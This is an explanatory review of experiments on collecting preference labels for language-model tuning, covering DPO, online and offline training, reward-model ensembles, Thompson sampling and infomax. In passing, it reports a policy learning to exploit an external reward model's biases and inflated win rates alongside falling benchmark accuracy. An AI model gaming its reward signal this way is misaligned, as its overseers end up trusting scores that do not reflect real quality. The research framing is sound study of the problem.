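# Exploratory versus passive collection of preference data for language models: the experimental evidence

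## Passive and exploratory ways of collecting preference labels

A language model trained only to predict text continues a prompt fluently, but often doesn't give the answer the user wanted. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then on preference labels. A preference label is a judgement, by a person or another model, of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. The best-known way to train on these labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI's InstructGPT popularised in 2022.

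Human preference labels are slow and expensive to collect, so it matters which ones are collected. Passive collection labels whatever pairs of responses the model produces. Exploratory collection selects prompts or responses whose labels should teach the model more, or pushes the model towards responses it has rarely tried. Exploration needs extra machinery, and experiments are needed to determine whether the benefits justify it.

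### One round of the loop

The model being tuned is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over responses to any prompt. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic loop in three steps. Suppose the prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of a news article. The policy independently samples two summaries, a labeller picks the better one, and an update to the policy's weights makes the winning summary more probable and the losing one less so. The next round samples responses from the slightly changed policy.

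Published experiments usually replace human labellers with a reward model (a model trained on preference labels to score responses) or a larger language model instructed to choose between responses. Many papers call the labeller the oracle.

Labellers are not consistent. Show the same two summaries to ten people and perhaps seven will pick the first. The usual way to model this is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and gives each response a hidden reward r:

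P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If A has reward 2 and B has reward 1, this comes to 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Rewards of 12 and 11 also give 0.73, because only the difference matters. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. The same formula can be written more briefly as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

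Developers fit a reward model by adjusting its scores to make their preference labels as probable as possible under the formula. Classic RLHF then trains the policy to get high scores, with a penalty for diverging from a reference policy, normally the supervised fine-tuned model.

### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. They start from a known result about the penalised objective. The best possible policy takes the reference policy's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Turned around, this means that any policy implies a reward: β times the log of how much more probable the policy makes a response than the reference does, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.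 Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the constant cancels. What remains is the loss for one labelled pair in direct preference optimization, or DPO:

loss = −log σ( β log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β log(π(l)/π₀(l)) )

Here w is the winning response and l the losing one. π(w) and π₀(w) are the probabilities that the current policy and the reference policy give to the winner. A log-ratio is positive if tuning has made that response more likely and negative if less likely. The σ turns the difference between the two log-ratios into the probability that the policy, treated as a reward model, assigns to the observed label. The −log makes the loss small when that probability is close to one.

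At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If tuning doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, then with β = 1 the bracket equals log 4, σ gives 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.22. With β = 0.1, the value Guo and colleagues used, the same shift raises σ only to 0.53. To reach 0.8, the winner's probability relative to the loser's would have to rise by a factor of about a million. A small β therefore lets the policy move far from the reference, where exploration matters most.

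A gradient step on the loss raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, scaled by one minus the σ term. A pair that the policy already ranks correctly and confidently therefore barely changes the model's parameters, while a pair that it ranks the wrong way round changes them much more. So labels differ in value even without exploration.

### Offline, iterative and online collection

Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO for a fixed set of labelled pairs. This collection is offline, meaning that all the labels exist before tuning starts, and often some other model wrote the responses. Iterative DPO runs a few large rounds, each of which samples pairs from the current policy, labels them and trains on them. Online DPO does this at every step, with smaller batches. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that the two differ only in batch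 size and number of updates.

Data are on-policy when the responses are sampled from the current policy. Sampling them without a rule for choosing informative ones is passive on-policy collection, the baseline that an exploratory method has to beat.

Online pipelines differ in where their labels come from. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, a large language model labelled every new pair. Other pipelines train a reward model once, on a fixed set of labels, and use it to judge everything the policy writes afterwards, so they can run for thousands of steps without querying the original labeller again. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) analyses a form of iterative DPO in which a reward model learns from the offline pairs, the policy writes several responses to each prompt, and the reward model picks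 the best and the worst for the next round of DPO. Studies of exploration, by contrast, count each new query to the labeller towards the total number of labels used.

### The gain from on-policy sampling alone

By 2024 there was good evidence that training on fresh responses (online) works better than training on a fixed dataset (offline). Guo and colleagues tuned a small Google model, PaLM 2-XS, with labels from the much larger PaLM 2-L. Human raters preferred the online DPO model's summaries in 63.74% of comparisons and the offline DPO model's in 7.69%, and called the rest ties. On prompts testing helpfulness, they preferred the online model's responses in 58.60% of comparisons and the offline model's in 20.20%. Offline DPO's performance improved at first and then dropped sharply around training step 3,500, while online DPO's kept improving.

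That comparison did not isolate the effect of on-policy sampling, because the offline model learned from existing human labels and the online model from PaLM 2-L's labels. The number of online labels was also not limited, and 2,000 steps used about 256,000 of them. The result depended heavily on the size of the labeller. Online DPO won 82.12% of automatic comparisons against offline DPO when PaLM 2-L supplied the labels, but only 35.8% when PaLM 2-XS did. The online model also wrote longer responses, which judges tend to favour, although it kept its lead when the raters' scores were grouped by length.

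Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, ran a tighter test. Their online and offline runs used the same initial labels, supplied by an 11-billion-parameter model. They compared the runs at equal KL divergence, a measure of how far the tuned policy has moved from the reference. Online training did better on all four datasets. They then trained offline on every pair that an online run had produced, in shuffled order. This data covered exactly the same responses, yet it helped little on three of the four datasets. It came close to the online result only on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The online advantage seems to have come mostly from timing, because the policy received labels on the responses it was producing at that moment. The policies were small (770 million parameters),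 a model simulated the human rater, and the comparison did not equalise compute.

Part of the gain may not come from fresh samples. Zhang and colleagues tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model with offline and iterative DPO, starting both from the same labels. Offline DPO reached an average win rate of 63.26%, and iterative DPO reached 72.69% after three rounds. They then trained a reward model on the fixed pairs and used its probabilities to soften the labels for offline training, without generating new responses. This variant reached 67.95%, closing about half the gap. The result is in some tension with the findings of Tang and colleagues, who also saw that separate preference models judge pairs more accurately than policies do, but found that a policy's accuracy as a judge did not predict the quality of its responses.

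On-policy data can also perform worse than off-policy data. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tuned three models for one round, using the same reward model to label on-policy and off-policy pairs so that any difference in results could not come from the labeller. They report win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares responses with a fixed set of reference answers, and the win rates are adjusted for response length.

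| Model | Before tuning | After fixed pairs | After on-policy pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.59 | 27.73 | 34.04 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.12 | 20.77 | 13.70 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.81 | 5.97 | 4.21 |

After Zephyr had been trained for one round on fixed pairs, a second round on its own responses added 12.5 points, while a second round on more fixed pairs added 3.0. Sun and colleagues suggest that a weakly tuned model first needs variety it cannot yet produce itself. In a cross-lingual experiment in *CroCo* (2026), online DPO against an external reward model stayed near its starting score, while offline DPO improved and held its gain. The paper attributes the online result to the policy learning to exploit the reward model's biases. According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), relying heavily on on-policy data can also make training unstable.

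For most well-tuned starting models, then, passive on-policy collection is already a strong method, and exploration has to improve on it. An experiment that compares an exploratory method with a fixed dataset measures the gain from on-policy collection and the gain from exploration together.

### Where exploration enters

Xie and colleagues distinguish theoretically between the benefits of on-policy sampling and exploration. On-policy sampling keeps the labels relevant to the current policy, but it cannot label a response that the policy never writes. Suppose the policy gives the best kind of answer to a prompt once in 10,000 samples. A thousand passive rounds draw 2,000 samples, so if the policy does not change in the meantime, the chance of seeing that answer at least once is about 18%. Researchers disagree about how often ordinary chat prompts are like this. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026)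 argue in *Random Is Hard to Beat* that modern pretrained models already sample responses varied enough that choosing among them at random works well.

Exploration can enter the loop through the pair, the prompt or the training loss.

Choosing the pair means sampling more than two responses and labelling only the two whose comparison should be most informative. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) sample sixteen responses per prompt and send for labelling the pair on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most. Their passive online version picks two of the sixteen at random. Pairs can also be chosen before tuning. Labelling teams often build a set of comparisons in advance and send it out in one batch, and *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) addresses this case. Rejection sampling also draws several responses and keeps two, but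 it keeps the ones with the highest and lowest reward-model scores and uses no estimate of uncertainty.

Some methods choose which prompts to label. The active method that Oh and colleagues test first selects the prompts on which the policy's responses are least predictable, then picks response pairs. *AERO* (2026) describes a scheme that sends prompts to the labeller when the reward models disagree and uses the reward models to label the rest.

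Another way to explore is to change the loss. Xie and colleagues add an optimistic bonus to the DPO loss that favours responses whose reward might be high but is not yet known. This can make the policy more likely to produce a response that would otherwise appear once in 10,000 samples, which picking the best two of sixteen samples would almost never find. It is also riskier than selection, because the policy itself moves towards responses that nobody has yet judged.

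### Epistemic uncertainty and label noise

Most selection rules target epistemic uncertainty, which more labels would remove. Label noise is the randomness that remains in each judgement no matter how many labels are collected. Asghari and colleagues illustrate the difference with pairs for a prompt that asks whether a comment about getting water from lettuce, berries and melons is positive or negative in sentiment, with no reasons given.

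One pair of responses is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and there is little reason to prefer either. A thousand labels would probably split about evenly, and the thousandth would be as hard to predict as the first. The disagreement is noise, so buying labels for this pair is close to a waste.

The other pair is "positive" and "Neutral." These answers differ in substance, and a labeller is likely to favour one fairly consistently. A reward model that has seen few such cases may be unable to predict which. A handful of labels would teach it the preference, which would carry over to similar prompts.

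A single reward model can fail to tell the two cases apart, since it may predict 0.5 for both, but an ensemble can distinguish them. Suppose four reward models all predict 0.5 for the pair of positives, but predict 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 that "positive" beats "Neutral." Both sets of predictions average 0.5, but only the second is spread out. A rule that labels the pair with an average prediction closest to 0.5 would rate the two pairs equally, while a rule that looks for spread would choose the pair with "Neutral." Disagreement is only a proxy, though, because four models trained on the same few labels can agree and all be wrong.

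Label noise also hurts performance. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 45% of the labels at random, offline DPO's average win rate fell to 37.62%. Iterative DPO, which used a reward model trained on the corrupted labels to evaluate each new batch, fell to 11.33%.

### Win rate and label efficiency

Win rate is the share of prompts on which a model's response is preferred to that of a fixed reference, which differs from study to study. Asghari and colleagues compare with the model before preference tuning, on 1,000 held-out prompts. Tang and colleagues compare with a strong policy that had access to the simulated rater's true preferences, on 2,048 prompts. A 60% win rate therefore means very different things in the two studies. Studies can also count wins differently. Asghari and colleagues average the labeller's preference probabilities, so a model whose response has a 0.6 chance of winning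 on every prompt scores 60%. Counting the favourite as the winner on each prompt would give the same model 100%.

A higher win rate does not always mean a better model. When Oh and colleagues tuned small models against a weak reward model, win rates often passed 90% while accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than ten points.

Label efficiency can be calculated from the same results. It is the number of labels a baseline needs to reach a given win rate, divided by the number the method needs. The win rates below are invented.

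| Labels | Offline | Passive on-policy | Exploratory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 56% | 60% | 62% |
| 20,000 | 58% | 62% | 64% |
| 40,000 | 60% | 64% | 66% |
| 80,000 | 62% | 66% | 68% |

With 20,000 labels, the exploratory method reaches a 64% win rate, two points higher than passive on-policy collection. The passive method needs 40,000 labels to reach 64%, so exploration needs half as many. Both comparisons describe the same two curves, although halving the labels sounds like the larger gain.

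The label efficiency figure depends more on the choice of baseline than on the choice of wording. At 62%, the exploratory method has used 10,000 labels and offline training has used 80,000, so the exploratory method's label efficiency relative to offline training is eight. Passive on-policy collection accounts for a factor of four, and exploration accounts for the remaining factor of two.

Label efficiency is also higher when the baseline's curve is flatter. In the table, the passive curve gains two points with each doubling of labels. If it gained only half a point per doubling, the same two-point lead would equal four doublings, so exploration would need only one-sixteenth as many labels. Small errors in win rate can also cause large errors in label efficiency. A win rate of 62% measured on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If the table's passive curve were 1.5 points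 higher, exploration's label efficiency would be about 1.2 instead of 2, and if it were 1.5 points lower, about 3.4.

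## Choosing response pairs by reward-model disagreement

To choose informative pairs, an exploratory method must estimate which labels it cannot yet predict. Two studies did this with an ensemble of small reward models, and both reported large savings in labels. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari et al., 2024) used the labels only to train a reward model, which then picked the best of many responses from a fixed language model. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen et al., 2024) also used the labels to update the language model.

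### An ensemble of small reward heads

Training twenty complete reward models would take about twenty times as much computation as training one. Both groups avoided this by splitting the reward model in two. A large pretrained transformer turns the prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text. A small network, the head, turns the embedding into a single reward. The transformer's weights stay frozen and every head uses the same embedding, so the transformer runs only once per response, however many heads there are.

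Each head had two hidden layers of 128 units. With an embedding of 1,000 numbers as input, a head has about 145,000 weights, so twenty heads have about 3 million. Dwaracherla and colleagues attached ten heads to Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, while Liu and colleagues attached twenty to a separate transformer with 400 million parameters.

Each head starts from its own random weights and learns from the same preference labels as the others. Its loss has two parts:

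loss for head k = −Σ log σ(r_k(w) − r_k(l)) + λ × (distance of head k's weights from their starting values)

The sum over the labelled pairs is the usual Bradley-Terry fitting term. The λ term pulls each head towards its own starting point, which keeps the heads from all converging to the same reward function.

A toy case shows why disagreement between the heads then tracks missing evidence. Suppose the embedding had only two numbers, one for a response's length and one for its politeness, and every pair labelled so far differed only in length. The labels would push all the heads towards a similar weight on length. They would contain no information about politeness, so each head would keep roughly the politeness weight it started with, positive in some heads and negative in others. The heads would therefore disagree about a polite answer and a curt one of equal length, and a few labels on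 such pairs would bring their predictions closer together.

The frozen transformer limits this method. If its embeddings for two responses are nearly identical, every head gives them nearly the same reward, and the ensemble shows almost no disagreement even where a person would see a clear difference.

Dwaracherla and colleagues found that performance improved with the size of the ensemble up to about ten heads and barely changed after that. To check whether the heads' disagreement was informative, they also compared the ensemble with a single reward model after 40,000 labels. The two predicted individual labels about equally well, but the ensemble was much better at predicting several labels jointly. For example, if a labeller judges the same pair ten times and picks the same response every time, a single model that predicts 0.5 for that response gives the ten labels a joint probability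 of about 0.001. An ensemble in which half the heads predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1 gives them about 0.17.

### Double Thompson sampling and infomax on one prompt

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is a rule for choosing between options with uncertain payoffs. It draws one plausible set of payoffs at random and chooses the option that is best with those payoffs, so it tries each option about as often as that option is likely to be the best. The exact version needs a probability distribution over all possible reward functions, which is intractable for large neural networks. In *Ensemble Sampling* (2017), Xiuyuan Lu and Benjamin Van Roy instead proposed maintaining a finite set of models and drawing one at random each time.

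Double Thompson sampling does this twice, to get two responses. Suppose the language model has written four responses to a prompt and the ensemble has three heads, with these invented rewards:

| Response | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| D | −3 | 0 | −1 |

Suppose the first draw gives head 3, which assigns its highest reward to A. A becomes the first response in the pair. The next draw gives head 1, which also ranks A highest. The pair needs two different responses, so the procedure draws again and gets head 2, which ranks B highest. The labeller then compares A with B. If the draws keep producing the same response, the version in Dwaracherla and colleagues stops after 30 attempts and picks the second response at random.

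No head ranks C or D first, so the rule can select them only through that fallback. Taking the two highest average rewards would also give A and B in this table, but the two rules can differ, because double Thompson sampling can select a response with a mediocre average if one head ranks it first.

Infomax selects the pair of responses whose outcome is most uncertain, regardless of how good the responses are. For every pair, each head gives a Bradley-Terry probability that one response beats the other, and infomax selects the pair whose probability has the largest variance across heads.

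| Pair | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A beats B | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.071 |
| A beats C | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.003 |
| A beats D | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.020 |
| B beats C | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.017 |
| B beats D | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.003 |
| C beats D | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.205 |

Infomax sends C and D to the labeller. Every head already scores both below A and B, so the label only shows which of the two weaker responses is better. Training on that label may still improve the heads' predictions on other prompts, but it doesn't help identify the best response to this one.

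### Picking the best of a hundred responses

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared these rules with two baselines. In each round they took 32 prompts from Anthropic's public helpfulness dataset and used Gemini Nano to generate 100 candidate responses to each. A selection rule chose two candidates per prompt, a simulated rater labelled the pair, and they trained the reward model on the most recent 3,200 labels.

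The simulated rater was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on Anthropic's human preference labels. It agreed with the human choice on 75.5% of helpfulness comparisons in the evaluation set. To imitate disagreement between people, it drew each label at random according to its Bradley-Terry probability. Two labels for the same pair matched about 62% of the time on average, roughly what a 75–25 split of opinion would produce.

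The passive baseline labelled two ordinary samples from Gemini Nano. The other baseline, Boltzmann exploration, used a single reward model with no uncertainty estimate. It picked responses at random with probabilities proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is the reward and τ is a temperature. With a high τ, this is nearly the same as passive collection, and with a very low τ, it picks the two highest-scoring responses. Temperatures near the bottom of the range worked best. A variant that always took the top-scoring response and drew only the other response at random did no better.

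For the final test, Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts, and the trained reward model picked the one it scored highest. The simulated rater then compared that response with a single ordinary response from Gemini Nano. Every method, including the passive baseline, used this best-of-100 step, so the comparison measures how good a reward model each set of labels produced. Gemini Nano's weights never changed, so the improvement over its ordinary responses came entirely from choosing among many samples, and a user would have to generate 100 samples per prompt to get it. Dwaracherla and colleagues defend best-of-100 sampling as a substitute for full reinforcement learning that avoids its sensitivity to training settings.

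Double Thompson sampling reached the highest win rates, averaged over five random seeds. It needed about a tenth as many labels to match the win rate that passive collection reached with 30,000. Dwaracherla and colleagues thought the saving would grow with more labels, perhaps to several orders of magnitude at billions of interactions, though they called their plots inconclusive.

The tenfold figure is hard to interpret because all the win-rate curves appeared to level off during the experiment, and a flat baseline curve inflates label efficiency. Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed the levelling off to the limited capacity of the reward models, and a bigger reward model might have changed the ratio in either direction.

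Infomax did very well in the early rounds but later fell far short of double Thompson sampling. The worked example suggests why. At the start the heads disagree about nearly everything, so almost any surprising label improves them. Later, much of the remaining disagreement may be about responses that already look poor, and infomax keeps collecting labels for them. Poor tuning seems unlikely to be the cause, because Dwaracherla and colleagues tuned the learning rate, the penalty strength and the number of training steps. Infomax benefited from more training steps per round, while the other methods began to overfit.

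The comparison with Boltzmann exploration is the best test of whether uncertainty helps. Both methods use a learned reward model to concentrate labels on promising responses, where the model must be accurate for a best-of-100 test. Double Thompson sampling also uses the ensemble's uncertainty, and it outperformed Boltzmann exploration by a large margin. The ensemble had ten networks and Boltzmann exploration used one, but the two reward models predicted individual labels about equally well, and widening the single network from 128 to as many as 2,048 units brought no substantial gain.

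A single prompt from the evaluation set, chosen as an illustration, shows the mechanism. The simulated rater preferred one response over another 57.5% of the time. Under Boltzmann exploration, the reward model came to rate the other response higher and never corrected this. Under double Thompson sampling, the predicted probability for the preferred response also dipped below one half at times, but the heads' predictions remained spread out, and after 40,000 labels the ensemble rated the preferred response higher.

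### Updating the language model as well

If the language model is fixed, better labels can only help the reward model choose among responses that the language model already writes. Liu and colleagues removed this limit with SEA (sample-efficient alignment). Asghari and colleagues, whose team overlaps with that of the 2024 DeepMind study, later removed it too.

SEA draws 20 responses to each prompt from the current policy, then picks one head at random and takes the response that head scores highest, as in Thompson sampling. How it chooses the second response depends on who labels the pair. If a live chatbot asks its users to compare two answers, both should be good, so SEA uses double Thompson sampling. If paid annotators do the labelling, a weak answer does no harm, so SEA picks the response whose comparison with the first has the highest variance across heads. In the example above, this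 rule pairs A with B again, because each is the other's most uncertain opponent. It would never pair C with D, since neither can be chosen as the first response. Most of the experiments in the paper use the rule for paid annotators.

The labelled pair then updates both the policy and the heads. The heads also train on five random batches of past labels at every step. After the first 1,000 samples, SEA sends only about 70% of its pairs to the labeller, and a randomly drawn head labels the rest. These synthetic labels train only the policy, so that the heads don't learn from their own predictions. Liu and colleagues use synthetic labels so that the policy will propose responses that individual heads score highly. They argue that training only on the labeller's choices would average away the ensemble's uncertainty.

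The SEA experiments used Pythia models of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters that had already been fine-tuned with supervised learning to summarise Reddit posts. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a strong public reward model, labelled each pair by choosing the response it scored higher. Each run had a budget of 50,000 labels, and each experiment used three seeds.

SEA does not depend on DPO, so Liu and colleagues also tried two other losses. If d is the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's, the DPO loss is −log σ(βd). The IPO loss is (d − 1/(2β))², which pulls d towards a fixed target, whereas DPO keeps increasing it. The SLiC loss is max(0, 1 − βd), which has no effect once d reaches 1/β.

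SEA beat offline training and passive online training at all three model sizes and with all three losses. At 1 billion parameters, offline training ended at a win rate of around 70% against the starting model with every loss. SEA improved on that most with DPO, where it needed between a fifth and a half as many labels as passive online DPO to reach the same win rate. *AERO* retested SEA on newer models in 2026, and SEA again beat passive online DPO.

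Liu and colleagues also ran two earlier exploratory methods with DPO. APL, which selects pairs using the rewards implied by the policy itself rather than a separate reward model, saved many labels at 1 billion parameters and almost none at 6.9 billion. The optimistic bonus of Xie and colleagues gave a small gain at 1 billion parameters and fell short at the larger sizes. Both methods ran with the settings recommended in their original papers, which may not suit a fully online setup, so the comparison probably understates their performance a little.

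The ranking of these two methods also depended on the labeller. When GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, supplied the labels, the curves became noisier. The optimistic bonus finished ahead of passive online DPO, while APL learned quickly but finished behind it. SEA still performed best.

### What the ablations separate

SEA contains several ingredients that could each explain its lead. Liu and colleagues took it apart at 1 billion parameters with DPO, comparing seven variants:

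| Variant | Pair selection | Synthetic labels | Response at test time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Passive | No | One from the tuned policy |
| 2 | Ensemble | No | One from the tuned policy |
| 3 (SEA) | Ensemble | Yes | One from the tuned policy |
| 4 | Passive | No | Best of several from the tuned policy |
| 5 | Ensemble | No | Best of several from the tuned policy |
| 6 | Ensemble | Yes | Best of several from the tuned policy |
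| 7 | Ensemble | No | Best of several from the untuned model |

Variant 2 beat variant 1, so choosing pairs with the ensemble helped even when the policy learned only from the labeller's own judgements. Variant 3 beat variant 2, so the synthetic labels helped further. The same order held among variants 4, 5 and 6, all of which used a learned reward model to pick the final response. Variants 4 and 5 differed only in how they chose pairs, so the gap between them shows the effect of that choice. Variant 7, which copies the design of Dwaracherla and colleagues, stopped improving once its reward model had converged.

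The paper shows these differences as learning curves and does not quantify each component's share of the gain. With 30% synthetic labels, the policy trains on 100 pairs for every 70 collected labels. If a synthetic label were as useful as a collected one, the extra pairs alone would reduce the number of collected labels needed by a factor of about 1.4, which is a rough upper bound on their direct contribution. SEA's total reduction was a factor of two to five. Synthetic labels may also help indirectly by passing on what the heads learned from training repeatedly on old labels, whereas online DPO trains on each pair as it arrives.

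How the heads produce synthetic labels may matter less than Liu and colleagues expected. In an ablation in *AERO*, labels from the average of all the heads did slightly better than labels from one random head over roughly the second half of the label budget. *AERO* uses synthetic labels only on prompts where the heads already mostly agree, so the result may not transfer to SEA.

The ablations do not separate the effect of using uncertainty from the effect of having a reward model. Variant 2 differs from variant 1 both in scoring 20 candidates with a learned reward model and in using the disagreement between heads to choose among them. No variant used a single reward head to choose pairs, the method Boltzmann exploration used in the DeepMind experiments. No variant combined passive pairs with synthetic labels either, which would show how much a reward model helps without selection.

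In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues changed only SEA's selection rule. The rule for paid annotators produced the best final policy, followed by a pure-uncertainty rule much like infomax, and then double Thompson sampling. During training, the labeller saw the best responses under double Thompson sampling and the worst under pure uncertainty, as one would expect if live users had to read them.

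So a rule that seeks only uncertainty did worse than double Thompson sampling in one study and better in the other, probably because the labels served different purposes. Dwaracherla and colleagues needed a reward model that could find the best of 100 responses, and comparisons between two strong candidates train that ability directly. In SEA, the same labels also trained the policy through DPO. Liu and colleagues point out that two similarly good responses produce a weak DPO update, and Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that pairs from double Thompson sampling made worse DPO training data than random pairs. Some of the advantage of SEA's preferred rule may therefore come from pairing a strong response with a weaker one, which requires a reward model but no estimate of uncertainty.

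### Controls that both studies lacked

Both studies compared methods at equal numbers of labels and let the compute vary. For each training prompt, Dwaracherla and colleagues' reward-model methods chose from 100 responses and SEA drew 20, while passive collection needs only two. Liu and colleagues put the total compute for all their experiments at about two years on one A100 GPU, but they did not report how much each method used to reach its win rate.

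A passive method that also generated 20 responses could use rejection sampling, training on the best and worst of them. Neither study ran this baseline. Boltzmann exploration is the closest method, but at the low temperatures that worked best, it compares two good responses instead of the best and worst.

SEA may also have started with extra information. The frozen transformer under its heads came from an existing model for ranking responses, so its embeddings probably already reflected something about human preferences. Passive online DPO had no access to that model.

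In the main experiments of both studies, the reward model that labelled the training pairs also determined the win rates. A method that learns this model's preferences faster will score higher, even if those preferences are quirks that people don't share. Neither study used an independent judge for those runs or adjusted the win rates for response length.

The simulated raters were also easier to learn from than people. The rater in Dwaracherla and colleagues was noisy, but its noise followed the Bradley-Terry formula, which the reward heads also use. Skywork's labels contained no noise. Human annotators sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of Bradley-Terry rewards can reproduce. An ensemble fitted to such labels could stay uncertain about some pairs however many labels are collected.

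Each study used one kind of prompt. Summaries of Reddit posts are judged by a fairly uniform standard, so a label on one post probably helps with the next. With a mix of chat prompts that includes code, advice and translation, a label on one prompt may help less with others, and the heads would have to learn more from the same number of labels.

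## Google DeepMind's claim of a tenfold saving in labels

In March 2026 Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that their model performed as well with fewer than 20,000 preference labels as it did after offline training with 200,000. They projected that with a million labels the saving would grow to a factor of about 1,000. Their experiment fixes some of the shortcomings of the 2024 studies, because its passive online baseline also has a learned reward model and draws sixteen responses to each prompt. But both savings are relative to offline training, not to that baseline.

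### Four arms and one round of training

Asghari and colleagues tuned a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, one of Google's open-weight language models, using about 200,000 prompts. A simulated rater built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and trained on human preference data, supplied all the labels. They compared four arms:

| Arm | When labels arrive | Who writes the labelled responses | Which pair the rater sees |
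| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offline | All before tuning | The model before tuning | No selection |
| Periodic | In a few large batches | The policy as of the latest batch | No selection |
| Online | Continuously | The current policy | Two of sixteen at random |
| Information-directed | Continuously | The current policy | The most uncertain pair of sixteen |

Each round of the information-directed arm starts with 64 prompts. The policy generates 16 responses to each, which makes 120 possible pairs per prompt. An ensemble picks one pair per prompt by the infomax rule, the rater labels it, and the 64 new labels update the reward model.

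The policy then learns from the reward model and never directly from the labels, unlike in DPO. It again writes sixteen responses to each prompt in a fresh batch of 64. The reward model scores them, and the policy trains on the best against the worst and on the second-best against the second-worst. This step uses no labels but takes more compute. A run of 20,000 labels takes about 310 rounds and 640,000 generated responses, at least 32 per label.

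Both online arms train their policies in the same way, on the responses a reward model scores highest and lowest, so the passive arm is a much better control than passive online DPO was in the SEA experiments.

However, the two arms also differ in their reward models. In the passive arm, a single linear layer turns the reward model's embedding of a response into a score. The information-directed arm replaces that layer with a network that has two hidden layers of 1,024 units, and this larger head produces the scores that train the policy. Some of the arm's lead could therefore come from a more flexible reward model rather than better-chosen labels. A fifth arm, with the larger head and random pairs, would have separated these effects.

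### How the ensemble differs from the 2024 versions

The ensemble has 100 members, compared with ten in the 2024 DeepMind study and twenty in SEA. Each member combines a small prior network, whose random weights never change, with a small network trained on the labels. The trained network learns to correct the prior network's random predictions where there are labels, but elsewhere those predictions remain uncorrected, so the members disagree. The earlier studies got a similar effect by pulling each head towards its starting weights.

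The bigger change is that the transformer no longer stays frozen throughout, as it did for the 2024 ensembles. Asghari and colleagues freeze it only while they train the ensemble. They also use the same labels to train the main reward model, including the transformer, so the embeddings can improve as labels come in. The extra networks add well under 5% to the reward model's nine billion parameters.

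Infomax's good performance is surprising because in 2024 the same rule started well but then fell far behind double Thompson sampling. A likely reason is that the candidates now come from a policy that improves during training, so fewer of them are poor. In 2024 they all came from the same fixed Gemini Nano, which kept producing poor answers for infomax to select for labeling. Double Thompson sampling was not one of the four arms, so it might still have done better.

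Asghari and colleagues print two examples of the pairs the rule selects before any tuning. In one, the prompt asks for the main reason, according to an attached article, for Executive Order 6102, the 1933 order against hoarding gold. The pair with the lowest variance consists of two nearly identical sentences. In the pair with the highest variance, both responses give the same correct reason, but one adds a bulleted explanation of the gold standard and the other quotes the article. A label on this pair would teach the reward model whether the rater prefers a longer explanation or a quotation, which the model may well need to learn, but it would teach nothing about correctness.

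### The affirmative nudge

Online training often improves a policy for a while and then ruins it. Asghari and colleagues call this "tanking" and describe it as common in RLHF. According to *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, offline methods are also notorious for collapsing when training continues too long, and they tend to shift probability onto responses outside the dataset.

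To fix this, the team adds a small positive constant, the affirmative nudge, to every training signal. Their policy update is a variation on REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. The policy writes a response, and the update changes the log of the response's probability in proportion to the signal the response receives. A positive signal makes the response more likely and a negative one less likely.

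Suppose the signal is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a response beats its partner, minus one half. If the best of sixteen responses has an 80% chance of beating the worst, the best gets +0.3 and the worst gets −0.3. A nudge of 0.05 turns these into +0.35 and −0.25. (These numbers are invented.)

The nudge helps because a response's log-probability can rise only to zero but can fall without limit. When training lowers the probability of a rejected response, some of that probability may shift to strange text that the policy has never sampled and the reward model has never scored. With the nudge, updates that raise the probability of sampled responses outweigh updates that lower it.

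This explanation is probably incomplete. In textbook REINFORCE, a constant added to every signal cancels out on average if the responses are random samples from the policy. Here the responses are the extremes of sixteen, and each update has a finite size, so the constant need not cancel. Its effect has to be measured, and Asghari and colleagues credit it with stopping the collapse.

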